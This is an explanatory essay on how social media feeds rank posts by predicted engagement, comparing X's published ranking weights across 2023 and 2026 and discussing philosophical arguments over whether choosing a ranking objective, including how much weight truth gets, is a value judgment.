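# Engagement Optimisation in Social Media Ranking as a Value Choice

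## How feeds are ranked and what engagement and accuracy mean

A social media feed is the list of posts a user sees on opening Facebook, Instagram, X or a similar service. There are more posts than anyone will read, so software puts them in order. Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts mainly by predicting what the user will do with each one, such as like it, reply, share it or watch it to the end. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, dates the switch to 2016 for Instagram and Twitter (now X) and to 2021 for Reddit. A post that is very likely to be shared can also be false. Researchers, regulators and the companies disagree about how much false material this kind of ranking brings into feeds, and about whether choosing a ranking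 rule is a technical or an ethical decision.

Engagement here means recorded behaviour towards a post. It includes likes, replies, reshares and clicks, as well as the seconds a user spends looking or watching, which the app logs automatically. An impression is a single display of a post on a screen and is not engagement. Bundtzen explains in *Suggested for You*, a 2022 paper for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, that an impression counts whether or not the user notices the post. Survey answers are not engagement either, because they are opinions given on request. Platforms ask small samples of users whether a post was worth their time, and the answers are scarce compared with records of behaviour.

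### One request, step by step

Facebook (2021) explained its system using an imagined user called Juan. Since Juan last logged in, his friend Wei has posted a photo of a cocker spaniel and another friend, Saanvi, has posted a video of her morning run. A Page he follows has posted an article on how to see the Milky Way, and a cooking group has posted four sourdough recipes. When Juan opens the app, Facebook's servers must order and return these posts almost at once.

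The servers first gather candidate posts. On Facebook these are the posts that Juan's friends, groups and Pages have shared with him since his last visit, older posts he never reached, and posts he has seen that have since started a conversation among his friends. The average user had more than 1,000 candidates a day in 2021. A small, fast model cuts them to about 500, because the models that do the main scoring are too slow to run on every candidate. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, still gives that figure. X, which published a new version of its ranking code in May 2026, draws on a wider pool for its main feed, "For You". One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches the whole platform for posts similar to those the user has engaged with. X then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from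 blocked or muted accounts.

Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely Juan is to take each of several actions on each remaining post. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, the method essentially looks at how similar users engaged with similar posts. The estimates rely mostly on past behaviour, which is recorded in large quantities. The essay estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos watched or skipped. The predictions are still weak for any single post. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with slightly more than five in a hundred. The models are much better at finding posts that will do well with large numbers of people.

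The system then has several predictions for each post and needs one number to sort by. The usual method is a weighted sum:

**S(u, p) = Σₖ wₖ · Pₖ(u, p)**

Here u is the user and p is the post. The index k runs over the behaviours that the system predicts, so k = 1 might stand for liking and k = 2 for replying. Pₖ(u, p) is the predicted probability, between 0 and 1, that user u will do k if shown post p. The weight wₖ sets how much behaviour k counts relative to the others. Σₖ adds up the products of weight and probability over all the behaviours, and S(u, p) is the resulting score. Facebook writes the same formula with other letters and lets the weights differ between people, since some show interest by liking and others by commenting.

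Suppose, with invented numbers, that Juan has a 20 per cent chance of liking Saanvi's video and a 1 per cent chance of sharing it, while for the Milky Way article the chances are 10 and 4 per cent. If a like and a share both have weight 1, the video scores 0.21 and the article 0.14, and the video goes on top. Raise the weight of a share to 5 and the scores become 0.25 and 0.30, so the article wins. Nothing about Juan or the posts has changed. (The weights that Facebook and X have actually used spread much wider than one to five.)

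Weights can also be negative. Four of the fifteen behaviours in X's published list are negative signals: marking a post as uninteresting, muting its author, blocking its author and reporting the post. If a report had a weight of −100, a predicted one-in-a-thousand chance that Juan would report the article would take 0.10 off its score and put the video back in front. The formula applies weights to predictions about this one viewer, so the likes and reports a post has already collected affect its score only indirectly, as evidence for those predictions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through a later release of X's code, explains why a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong. The claim came from dividing one weight by another as if they applied to counts.

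Sorting by score gives a first draft of the feed, which further rules then change. Facebook breaks up runs of the same kind of post, so that Juan does not get five videos in a row. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and adjusts those of posts from accounts the user does not follow. It then picks the highest-scoring posts and removes any that its filters class as spam, violence or gore. Advertisements go in near the end. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a full ranking function often has hundreds of terms and adjustments beyond the basic sum, so the formula above describes only the core of the system.

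None of the fifteen behaviours X predicts concerns whether a post is true. Facebook predicts a broader set of things, using more than 100 models according to an undated Meta page. One model predicts whether the user would find a linked news article informative, which is still a forecast of the reader's opinion. When ranking does take truth into account, it tends to do so separately from the sum of predictions. The same page lists a "false" rating from an independent fact-checker among the signals Facebook may use, in a group that includes signals for showing problematic posts lower in the feed.

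The order of a feed matters partly because users do not see every post in it. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30 per cent of the posts in their feeds. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of position directly in *The Ranking Effect*. They showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts, with the same ten posts rotated through different positions, and asked them to pick the ones they would like to read more about. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of its being picked by about 40 per cent, though few participants named position as a reason for their choices. Position did not significantly affect how trustworthy people thought a post was. The setting was artificial, since participants saw a still image of only ten posts, and posts lower down in a live feed of hundreds presumably fare worse.

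### Why platforms rank this way

Most large platforms depend on advertising. They can show more advertisements to people who stay longer and return more often, so managers watch figures such as daily active users and average time spent. Those figures are of little help to software that must decide which of 500 posts to show a user first, because no one can trace a user's return next month to a single post. Engagement can be measured for every post within seconds, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes it as a proxy because users who engage are more likely to return and bring in advertising revenue. Experiments inside the companies support the link between engagement and return visits.

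The companies describe the purpose of ranking differently. Facebook says it aims for long-term value for its users, and that it surveys them to learn which interactions they find meaningful and sets its ranking weights accordingly. This aim is compatible with seeking engagement, since people return to a service they find worthwhile, but the two conflict when a post holds attention that its viewers later regret giving.

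"Platforms maximise engagement" can therefore refer to any of four levels that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish. A company sets broad goals, such as revenue or daily users. Its teams have targets for six to twelve months, and they measure progress by comparison with a group of users who did not get the new features. A proposed change must pass a test of a week or two on measures such as clicks. Finally, a function scores each post. Below, *ranking objective* refers to this last level, the quantity that engineers build the ranking system to maximise. A company may have revenue as a broad goal but use a ranking objective that does not include it.

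### Chronological feeds and amplification

To find out what ranking does, most researchers compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, usually including whatever those accounts have reshared. Facebook and X both still offer a chronological feed as an option. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. Cunningham and colleagues report that the chronological feeds in the companies' own long-running experiments typically keep some filters for quality and some rules for variety, while the ranked feeds use many factors besides engagement.

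Amplification is the extra exposure a post, or a type of post, gets under one ranking rule compared with a stated baseline. It can be expressed as a ratio of exposure under the rule to exposure under the baseline. Suppose a news site's stories make up 10 of every 100 posts in people's ranked feeds. If they would have made up 5 of every 100 in the same people's chronological feeds, ranking has doubled the site's exposure. But if the site's stories make up 20 of every 100 posts available on the platform, ranking has halved its exposure relative to that baseline. Both statements are correct, so saying that the platform "amplified" the site is ambiguous without stating the baseline.

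*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of how such systems might serve aims beyond engagement, finds that many definitions of "amplified" amount to "shown". A feed has limited room, so showing one kind of post always displaces others. The survey also criticises both common baselines for measuring amplification. If the baseline is a type's share of everything available, a spammer who floods the platform raises that baseline, so measured amplification can fall while the spam reaches more people. A chronological baseline suits X, which began as a newest-first service, but YouTube has no natural equivalent, and newest-first feeds favour whoever posts most often. In *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) doubt for similar reasons that the word belongs in legislation. Researchers can use it safely if they state the baseline.

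One recent audit explicitly uses the chronological feed as its baseline. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the American election of November 2024. A language model playing a fixed character operated each account and browsed both the For You feed and the chronological one. The For You feed amplified toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts relative to the chronological feed. Because For You also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, the two feeds differ in their pool of candidate posts as well as their order. The result therefore describes the feed as a whole and cannot be attributed to the engagement formula alone.

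### Accuracy and its stand-ins

The audit did not measure accuracy, meaning whether the claims in a post are true, and few studies of ranking do. Someone would have to identify the claims in each post and judge them against the evidence. Many posts, such as jokes, opinions and holiday pictures, contain nothing to check. Professional fact-checkers cover only a small fraction of the rest, and they choose claims that are already spreading or look suspicious, so their verdicts are not a representative sample of what people see.

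Researchers therefore mostly rate the source. A low-credibility source is a publisher or account that raters or fact-checkers have found to repeatedly publish falsehoods. With a list of these sources, a computer can quickly check the web addresses in millions of posts without further human judgment, and other researchers can repeat the count. This is why the share of a feed that comes from low-credibility sources has become the usual measure.

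Rating sources instead of individual claims misclassifies some posts. A correct football result from a low-credibility site counts as bad information, while a reputable newspaper's mistake counts as good, as does a true newspaper story that a user has posted under a false caption. The method also leaves out posts without links, including most videos and pictures, unless the raters have judged the account itself. These errors do less harm when a study compares two feeds, because they affect both, but only if the feeds have a similar mix of links, videos and plain text. Findings about sources are therefore indirect evidence about whether claims are true, and this evidence is strongest for linked news.

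Other studies measure properties that people often mention alongside falsehood. Toxic posts are rude or abusive, partisan posts favour one political side, and emotional posts express or provoke strong feeling. Any of these can be true, such as an angry post about a real corruption case, and a calm, courteous post can still recommend a useless cancer cure. Some of the best-known findings about engagement concern tone rather than accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that each additional moral-emotional word made a Twitter message 12 per cent more likely to be shared, and another study which found that posts about the opposing political side were shared about twice as often as posts about the writer's own. Both findings help to explain why a feed ranked by engagement might grow angrier. Concluding that the feed would also become less accurate requires separate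 evidence that angry or partisan posts are more often false than the posts they displace.

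## What it means for a ranking objective to embed a value

Philosophers of technology have long debated the neutrality thesis, which holds that technical things are morally neutral and that only what people do with them is good or bad. On this view, a ranking formula is only arithmetic and has no values of its own. Heyndels (2023) notes in *Technology and Neutrality* that explicit defences of the thesis are hard to find in philosophy, though many people elsewhere treat it as obvious. The mathematician Hannah Fry, for instance, has applied it to algorithms, writing that none is good or evil in itself.

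### The neutrality thesis and its critics

Joseph Pitt made the most explicit case that technology is value-neutral in a 2014 book chapter. Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, of a kind that motivates action. Endorsements belong to people, and Pitt sees no way to find them in things. The best-known example against neutrality is a set of low road bridges on Long Island that supposedly kept buses, and so poor and black New Yorkers, away from a public beach. On a blueprint, the height of such a bridge is one number among many, and Pitt sees no principled way to call it a human value and the depth of the roadbed mere engineering. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument in two premises. The first is that an artefact embodies a value, in any sense worth discussing, only if someone can identify the value by observing the artefact.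 The second is that nobody can do that.

Pitt also argues that even if a product did contain values, "one should probably shrug and say 'so what?'" Designers, managers and marketers all bring values to their decisions about a product, so it would contain too many for anyone to tell whose they were.

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) took the story of the bridges from a biography of the planner Robert Moses, and scholars have since disputed it. Two of Winner's other examples matter more here because nobody in them intended harm. Buildings, buses and pavements shut many disabled people out of public life, mostly through long neglect. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that saved five to seven dollars a ton but cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000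 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Winner found no evidence of a plot, but called the harvester an embodiment of a social order that rewards some people and punishes others. By "politics" Winner means arrangements of power and authority, which is narrower than values in general, but the examples show that a design can favour some people over others before anyone puts it to a good or bad use.

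Van de Poel and Kroes (2014) argue in *Can Technology Embody Values?* that an artefact embodies a value when its properties can bring that value about because designers gave it those properties for that purpose. A sea dike embodies safety because its function is to stop flooding, engineers design it to legal safety standards, and its function is hard to distinguish from the value of safety. An ordinary knife may serve someone's health by cutting bread, but it does not embody health because health is not part of its function. An embodied value is only a potential, and whether it is realised depends on the artefact's surroundings. A speed bump, for example, embodies road safety even if someone installs it on a racing track to test drivers' skill.

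The philosopher Michael Klenk objects to making intentions part of the definition. Suppose a rival company copied X's published ranking code for a purpose of its own. The two feeds would work identically, yet van de Poel and Kroes would have to accept that they embody different values. Intentions are also hard to recover years later, and they stay fixed even when people find new uses for an object. Klenk looks instead at affordances, the actions that an object makes possible or easy for people in given circumstances. In his view, an artefact embodies a value if it gives people an ability that there is reason to welcome or to oppose. Since a spoon can also be used to kill, though far less easily than a rifle, Klenk grades affordances by how many people gain the ability, how likely they are to succeed and how normal the circumstances are.

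This account fits people who post better than people who read. Someone who wants attention and learns that the feed favours posts that get replies has gained the ability to win an audience by provoking an argument. A reader who finds a false post at the top of the feed has not exercised any ability. To cover readers, the account would need to include what a design does to people as well as what it lets them do.

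Heyndels answers Pitt's demand that someone point to the value by arguing that Pitt has confused a value, such as fairness, with a person's endorsement of it. Heyndels adds that no one can describe an artefact as an artefact in purely physical terms, because its function makes it one. The same is true of a ranking system, which without its function is a long series of multiplications. Ranking code is an easier case than a bridge because its weights are numbers that one can point to. Unlike changing a memory limit, changing a weight can reverse the order of two posts.

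### Three meanings of "embeds a value"

Someone who says that a feed embeds a value may mean that its designers hold the value, that its design trades one good against another at some rate, or that its design promotes the value in practice. These claims can be true or false independently, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Designers' values are facts about people, and the evidence for them is in design documents, internal messages, testimony and the alternatives a team turned down. Miller gives the example of a computer game for teaching girls to program, whose designers named autonomy and gender equity as guiding values in their design documents. Outsiders rarely see such documents for a commercial feed. Guessing at motives from the finished product is risky, because one feature can serve several aims. Designers might put a negative weight on reports out of concern for users who would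 find a post offensive, or only to avoid losing customers. Good intentions also prove little about the result, since people who care about health can still build a faulty pacemaker.

A ranking formula shows how the system trades one outcome against another. Take the score w₁P₁ + w₂P₂, where P₁ and P₂ are the predicted probabilities of two actions and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. If P₁ falls by one percentage point, P₂ must rise by w₁/w₂ points to keep the score the same, so the ratio of the weights is the rate of exchange. If a reply had a weight of 10 and a like a weight of 1 (invented numbers), a one-point rise in the predicted probability of a reply would offset a ten-point fall in that of a like. This rate depends only on the weights, not on what anyone believed or intended. An auditor without the formula could estimate it by observing which posts rank higher when the predictions differ,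 but only roughly, since the predictions are hidden too.

The rate compares predicted behaviours, however, and a reply is not good in itself. It may be a kind word or an insult. A feed that counts replies ten times as much as likes can be said to value conversation over enjoyment only if replies indicate conversation and likes indicate enjoyment. In *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, Bernstein, Christin and colleagues make a similar inference. They argue that feed algorithms already embed values because they encode a notion of which content is good, and that these are mainly the individual user's agency, enjoyment and stimulation, at the expense of values that concern a whole society. The list of predicted behaviours shows that the formulas centre on the individual. Whether they favour enjoyment depends on what engagement indicates, and Bernstein and colleagues also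 point out that people can be attracted to content that conflicts with their values.

To show that a ranking design has an effect, researchers need to compare its outcomes with those under a stated alternative, preferably in an experiment. Without that comparison, a feed full of false posts may only reflect what its users write. A design's effects can also differ from its purpose. If a platform gives replies more weight to encourage conversation and gets quarrels, its formula still favours replies, but the platform has not promoted conversation.

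In the following sections, an *embedded value* is a value that a design promotes or ranks above others, whether or not anyone intended it to. The term therefore covers the design's trade-offs and effects but not the personal beliefs of its engineers.

### The argument from inductive risk

Another route to the conclusion that technical choices involve values comes from the philosophy of science. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot keep values out of their work even when they only want to know what is true:

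1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to accept a false hypothesis or to reject a true one.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a question of value.
6. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

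Miller illustrates this with a new and much cheaper way to cast concrete ceilings. How sure must engineers be that it is safe? Elementary decision theory gives the answer a precise form. Let p be the probability that the method is safe, A the cost of adopting it if it is unsafe, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is safe. Adopting has an expected cost of (1 − p)A and rejecting has an expected cost of pR, so adopting is better when

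**p > A / (A + R)**

If an unsafe ceiling is 99 times as bad as paying for the old method unnecessarily, p must exceed 0.99. If it is only nine times as bad, p must exceed 0.9. Tests of the concrete can raise or lower p, but they cannot determine how many lives a given saving is worth.

Heather Douglas later extended the argument to decisions scientists make well before they accept a hypothesis. Pathologists who examine slides of rat liver for tumours must classify the borderline cases somehow, and counting more of them as tumours produces more false alarms but fewer missed tumours. Richard Jeffrey's well-known reply to Rudner is that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis and leave the decision to others. Ranking software calculates probabilities and accepts no hypotheses, as Jeffrey suggests, but it also has to choose which post to put at the top of the feed, and that choice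 has consequences.

The argument applies directly to some parts of a feed. Removing a post as spam means treating the hypothesis that it is spam as true, so a spam filter's threshold depends on how bad it is to delete an honest post compared with showing a fraudulent one. Software that tries to detect false posts raises the same problem. The first premise does not apply to the choice of a ranking objective, because "maximise predicted engagement" is an instruction, which cannot be true or false.

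A company may still rely on a hypothesis to justify its objective, such as that engagement is a good enough sign of what users value. If the company wrongly accepts this hypothesis, people get feeds they regret, and if it wrongly rejects it, the company loses a plentiful signal that is easy to collect. How much evidence it should demand depends on how serious each error would be compared with the other, as Rudner argued. A company that claims only that engagement predicts return visits relies on a different hypothesis, and a mistake about that one would mainly harm the company.

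But the value judgment comes mainly from deciding which outcomes count and by how much, rather than from uncertainty. If a platform knew exactly what every user would do with every post, and which posts were true, no one could accept a false hypothesis, and inductive risk would disappear. Someone would still have to decide how much a reply counts relative to a like and whether truth counts at all. Even if software tunes the weights, someone has to choose the target. The calculation resembles the one in Rudner's case because both multiply a probability by a number for how much the outcome matters. A scientist can leave that number unstated, but ranking engineers have to write theirs into the code or choose the target that determines it.

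### Four hard cases

The maker of a bread knife has traded sharpness against the risk to fingers, so the design favours some goods over others. But the knife is close to neutral between slicing a loaf and stabbing a neighbour, because the person holding it decides. A feed leaves its user less to decide. The user's past behaviour shapes the predictions, but the company has chosen what the predictions are for, and the posts are already in order when the app opens. Sorting software with its weights left blank is more like the knife, or like the hygrometer that van de Poel and Kroes discuss, which measures humidity for anyone and does not embody the value of protecting paintings, even when it hangs in a museum. Once engineers fill in the weights, the software has a particular purpose built into it.

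Designers of a random feed who want to favour nobody must still choose between treating posts equally and treating people equally. If every candidate post has the same chance of appearing, an account that has posted twenty times gets twenty times the exposure of an account that has posted once. Drawing an account at random and then one of its posts would give the two accounts equal exposure, but would make each post by the busier account less likely to appear. Neither rule considers accuracy, so if a fifth of the candidates are false and falsehood is unrelated to how often people post, about a fifth of the feed will be false too. Both rules are neutral in the sense that they ignore truth, but their effects are not neutral compared with those of a rule that takes truth into account.

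The chronological feed ranks posts by time, but it is the most important test in practice because many people think of it as unranked. A post that is one second newer ranks above an older one, however much more interesting, useful or true the older one is. This can give frequent posters a large advantage. Suppose a reader follows one account that posts twelve times a day and 48 that post once a day, at scattered times, and reads the ten newest posts on opening the app. On average, those ten cover the last four hours and include two from the busy account, while each of the others has a one-in-six chance of appearing. If the busy account doubles its output, its share rises to more than three of the ten, and the chance for each of the others drops to about one in seven. The rule has this effect even if nobody wanted it. The designers may have chosen it because it was simple to build, or because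 it lets users decide whom they hear from.

A chronological feed uses no information about what a post contains, so it does not directly favour any opinion or tone. It can fairly be called neutral about content, but not between authors, because it shows more posts from people who post often. Whether this helps or harms accuracy depends on whether frequent posters are more or less reliable than infrequent ones, which has to be measured. A study that compares an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one is therefore comparing two rules that each favour some authors or posts over others.

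The remaining case is an objective whose designers never thought about truth. They may care about it a great deal, but the formula gives accuracy a weight of zero, so any gain in score outweighs any loss of accuracy. If a false post scores 0.31 and a true one 0.30, the false one ranks first, however harmful the falsehood is. The overall effect on accuracy depends on how users respond to false posts. If users were quick to report them, a negative weight on reports would favour accuracy indirectly. If false posts attract more replies and shares than true ones, the same formula would spread them.

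The accounts of embedded value disagree about this case. Van de Poel and Kroes would not say that the objective embodies untruth, because nobody designed it for that. On their account, a system can still be criticised for failing to embody a value it ought to have, and whether its designers are to blame is a separate moral question. For Winner, neglect is enough, as with buildings that disabled people could not enter. Miller adds that an unintended effect can expose an assumption that a system's designers never noticed. In one widely viewed video, a Hewlett-Packard camera follows a white woman's face as it moves but not a black man's. Presumably no one at the company wanted that result, but Miller suggests that it may reveal a tacit judgment about which customers' needs mattered.

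### If every design embeds values, is the claim empty?

According to the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center (2023), its director, Kirsten Martin, argues that optimising recommendations for engagement alone is inherently value-laden. The analysis of trade-offs supports her claim, because an objective with any single aim gives no weight to anything else. A feed ranked purely by accuracy would be just as value-laden, since it would put a dull true post above a friend's wedding photograph.

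Rieder, Gordon and Sileno (2023), in *Mapping Value(s) in AI*, find norms in many places besides the objective. Using YouTube as their example, they ask how a recommendation system comes to define a "good" recommendation, and they propose studying three layers: the technical knowledge engineers bring with them, including their field's habits about what counts as good performance; the company's situation, including its business model and legal pressures; and the working system itself. Norms enter through the choice of what to optimise, the data a company collects, the tests it uses to judge a change and the way the screen presents the results. Some arise only in operation, as the system and its users adapt to each other, so studying the source code or the designers' intentions would miss a good deal. Rieder and colleagues offer a research programme with short illustrations and do not claim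 to have established what YouTube's values are.

The view that norms enter at every stage of every system also invites the strongest form of Pitt's objection, because if every system embeds values, saying that a particular feed does so is uninformative. Pitt argues that all human decisions, including those about technology, involve value judgments of the kind Rudner described, so technology is "value-laden" only in the trivial sense that everything people decide is.

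Miller answers that values in technology are special because they last. Low bridges keep blocking buses after attitudes to race have changed, and making the New York subway fully accessible now would mean digging up much of it. The argument is weaker for ranking, because engineers can change a weight far more easily than a city can raise a bridge. It still has some force for the software and audiences built up around the weights. Old software is hard to replace because no one fully remembers why each part is there, and people who have built an audience under one rule have reasons to resist another.

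A better answer to Pitt's objection is to name the goods a formula weighs and the rate at which it trades them. Every city budget reflects priorities, so saying that one does is uninformative. It is informative to say that a city spends twenty times as much on roads as on libraries, because the city could have spent the money differently. Similarly, "this formula counts one reply as much as ten likes and gives no weight to accuracy" describes one design and rules out countless others. Pitt's objection succeeds against the general claim that a formula embeds values, but not against a specific claim like this one, which can be made without settling whose values the numbers express.

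Heyndels also mentions that an artefact might be neutral because it embodies conflicting values that cancel each other out, but doubts that such a sum even makes sense. In a ranking formula the sum would at least be possible, because the weights put every predicted behaviour on a single scale. But whether two terms cancel would then depend on the weights.

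## Where value judgments enter the ranking formula

Most of the decisions behind a feed's ranking score mix a forecast with a judgment. The probability that a user will reply to a post is a forecast, which engineers can check. If a model gives a thousand posts a 1 per cent chance of a reply, about ten should get one. The weight given to a reply is a judgment, because engineers can't tell from logs of user behaviour whether it should be 5 or 13.5 until someone has decided what the feed is for. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster*, divide X's system the same way, treating the predicted probabilities as forecasts and the weights as the platform's judgment.

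### Which behaviours to predict

A behaviour can add to the score only if someone has decided to predict it. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. YouTube then switched to expected watch time. The company had decided that clicks were the wrong thing to predict, even though its predictions of them may have been accurate.

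Engineers also have to define each behaviour. Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023, and Brigadir and Boykis (2023) annotated it in *Awesome Twitter Algo*. Opening the conversation under a post counted only if the user then liked or replied to something, or stayed for at least two minutes. Brigadir and Boykis interpret the two-minute rule as a defence against posts that tempt people into the comments and then disappoint them. A reply counted whether it was friendly or hostile. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a separate, much larger weight, although authors also engage with insults.

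Another such choice is whether to count attention that people give without deciding to. The 2023 formula had no term for pausing over a post while scrolling. A second essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, on the code release, welcomed the omission because people stare at trashy posts they would never share. X has since added a small weight for every second a user is likely to spend on a post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in X's August 2026 release, compared with fifteen in the list X published earlier, but the published weights still include none for whether a post is true.

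### What each behaviour is worth

In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula. Engineers change the weights often, so they store them in a file separate from the code. In the first version of that file, a reply had a weight of 27, which Messing (2023) discusses in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*. Twitter soon replaced it with a version in which a reply had a weight of 13.5. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduces this version in full.

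X's early 2026 releases described the structure of the new system but left out the numbers, which X released in August. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) copies them from X's repository. Social Media Today gives matching rounded figures, based on a Business Insider reporter's reading of the same code.

| Predicted action | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|
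| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75.0 | not listed |
| Quote | not listed | 5.0 |
| Share by direct message | not listed | 5.0 |
| Share by copying the link | not listed | 20.0 |
| Follow the author | not listed | 4.0 |
| Time spent on the post | not listed | 0.004 per second |
| Mute the author | −74.0, one prediction for all three | −58.8 |
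| Mark as not interesting | | −43.2 |
| Block the author | | −31.2 |
| Report | −369.0 | −234.0 |

In 2023, the formula gave the predicted probability of a reply 27 times the weight of that of a like. In August 2026, it gave a reply ten times the weight. A copied link, which had no listed weight in 2023, now counts forty times as much as a like.

According to a comment in X's code, cited by both *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and Foreground Digital, each weight reflects how often people take an action as well as how much X values it. Few users ever report a post, so the predicted probability of a report is tiny and needs a huge weight to affect the ranking at all. The −234 weight therefore does not mean that X considers a report 468 times as important as a like.

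Adjusting the weights for how rare each action is still involves a value judgment. If engineers scaled every weight so that each action contributed the same amount to the average post's score, they would be deciding that likes, replies and reports deserve equal influence.

An invented example shows how much can depend on one weight. Post A is accurate and post B is false. For a certain user, the model predicts these probabilities:

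| | Like | Repost | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (accurate) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Post B (false) | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

With the 2023 weights for these three actions, A scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.010 = 0.165. B scores 0.5 × 0.14 + 1 × 0.05 + 13.5 × 0.004 = 0.174, so the false post goes first by a small margin. Changing only the reply weight gives:

| Reply weight | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
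|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (first version, 2023) | 0.300 | 0.228 | A |
| 13.5 (replacement, 2023) | 0.165 | 0.174 | B |
| 5.0 (August 2026) | 0.080 | 0.140 | B |

If w is the reply weight, the two scores are equal when 0.03 + 0.010w = 0.12 + 0.004w, which gives w = 15. The false post ranks first below that weight, and the accurate post ranks first above it. The forecasts are the same in every row.

A heavier reply weight helps the accurate post in this example only because A is the post people reply to. If the false post had drawn the replies, the same change would have helped it instead. Changing a weight also doesn't always reorder a whole feed. B's lead at 13.5 was narrow, and Li and Gao's simulation suggests that X's new weights would barely alter the overall order of posts.

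Predicted reports could also reverse the order. With the August 2026 weights, B leads by 0.06. If B's predicted chance of being reported were higher than A's by more than one in 3,900, B's extra penalty would exceed 0.06 and A would rank first. The reversal depends on users reporting posts because they are false, but users may also report posts because they dislike them.

### How the predictions are combined

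Adding up the weighted predictions is also a decision. In a sum, any action can make up for any other at a fixed rate, so a high enough chance of likes can offset a low chance of a reply. Engineers could instead require a minimum chance of a reply before likes and reposts count, which is close to the remedy that Li and Gao propose. With the same predictions and weights, if engineers ignored likes and reposts for any post with a reply probability below 0.005, B would keep only the 0.02 it gets from replies, while A would still score 0.08.

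X also varies the weight of a reply according to who wrote the post. When the user and the author follow each other and the post is an original one, the August 2026 code adds 15 to the reply weight, raising it to 20. This favours conversation between people who know each other. If post A had come from such an author, it would have scored 0.23, well above B. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the bonus does little for a friend's post that the user is unlikely to answer.

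Other adjustments multiply the finished score. X cuts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow to 75 per cent, and does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. When several posts by one author are in the same batch, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent and the third about 44 per cent, with a floor of 25 per cent for later posts. These rules may rest partly on predictions, for example that people tire of seeing the same author, but they also determine how X divides attention among authors.

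In 2023 the code contained a multiplier with no obvious basis in a forecast about the reader. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for users who followed them and by two for users who did not. If A's author had paid and B's had not, A would have scored at least 0.33 against B's 0.174. If only B's author had paid, the falsehood would have won by a wide margin. (Doubling a score does not double a post's audience, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the release warns, because reach also depends on how each user responds.)

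### How long to wait before judging success

Twitter did not explain, in its code or elsewhere, how it had chosen the 2023 weights. Brigadir and Boykis expected that engineers had tuned them by experiment. Such experiments would still require judgment, because someone has to choose what to measure and when to read the result.

Facebook once found that sending people more notifications raised their engagement at first but lowered it over a year. A team that read the result after two weeks would have kept the change. The effect at each date can be forecast, but how much the later result should count, and whether it is worth delaying a product for a year to find out, are value judgments. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, companies can seldom run a test for even six months because that is too slow, though they do run long tests for a few especially important decisions.

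Twitter's publicly stated aim was to maximise "unregretted user minutes". Brigadir and Boykis could not find out how the company measured regret. Users may give a different answer as they close the app than they would a month later, so even this aim, which sounds less crude than counting clicks, requires choosing when to ask.

A test of any length would miss some effects of false posts. A person who enjoys election misinformation may use the app more because of it, which the test would count as a success. If misinformation damages an election, it affects people in both the test and comparison groups, as well as people who have never used the app. The difference between the groups, which is all the experiment measures, might not change. A company that tunes its weights by return visits therefore does not account for this kind of harm, even if it runs every test correctly.

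### The implied price of accuracy

Engineers could put accuracy into the formula by adding one more term, w_T · q, where q is an estimate of the probability that the post is true and w_T is the weight on truth. Suppose the estimates are 0.9 for post A and 0.2 for post B. With a reply at 5.0, A then scores 0.08 + 0.9w_T and B scores 0.14 + 0.2w_T. A comes first when

**w_T > (0.14 − 0.08) / (0.9 − 0.2) ≈ 0.086**

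A like predicted with certainty adds 0.5 to a post's score, so a truth weight of 0.086 values certainty that a post is true at about a sixth of a certain like. If the reply weight is 13.5, the gap between the posts is only 0.009, and a truth weight of about 0.013, roughly a fortieth of a certain like, is enough to close it.

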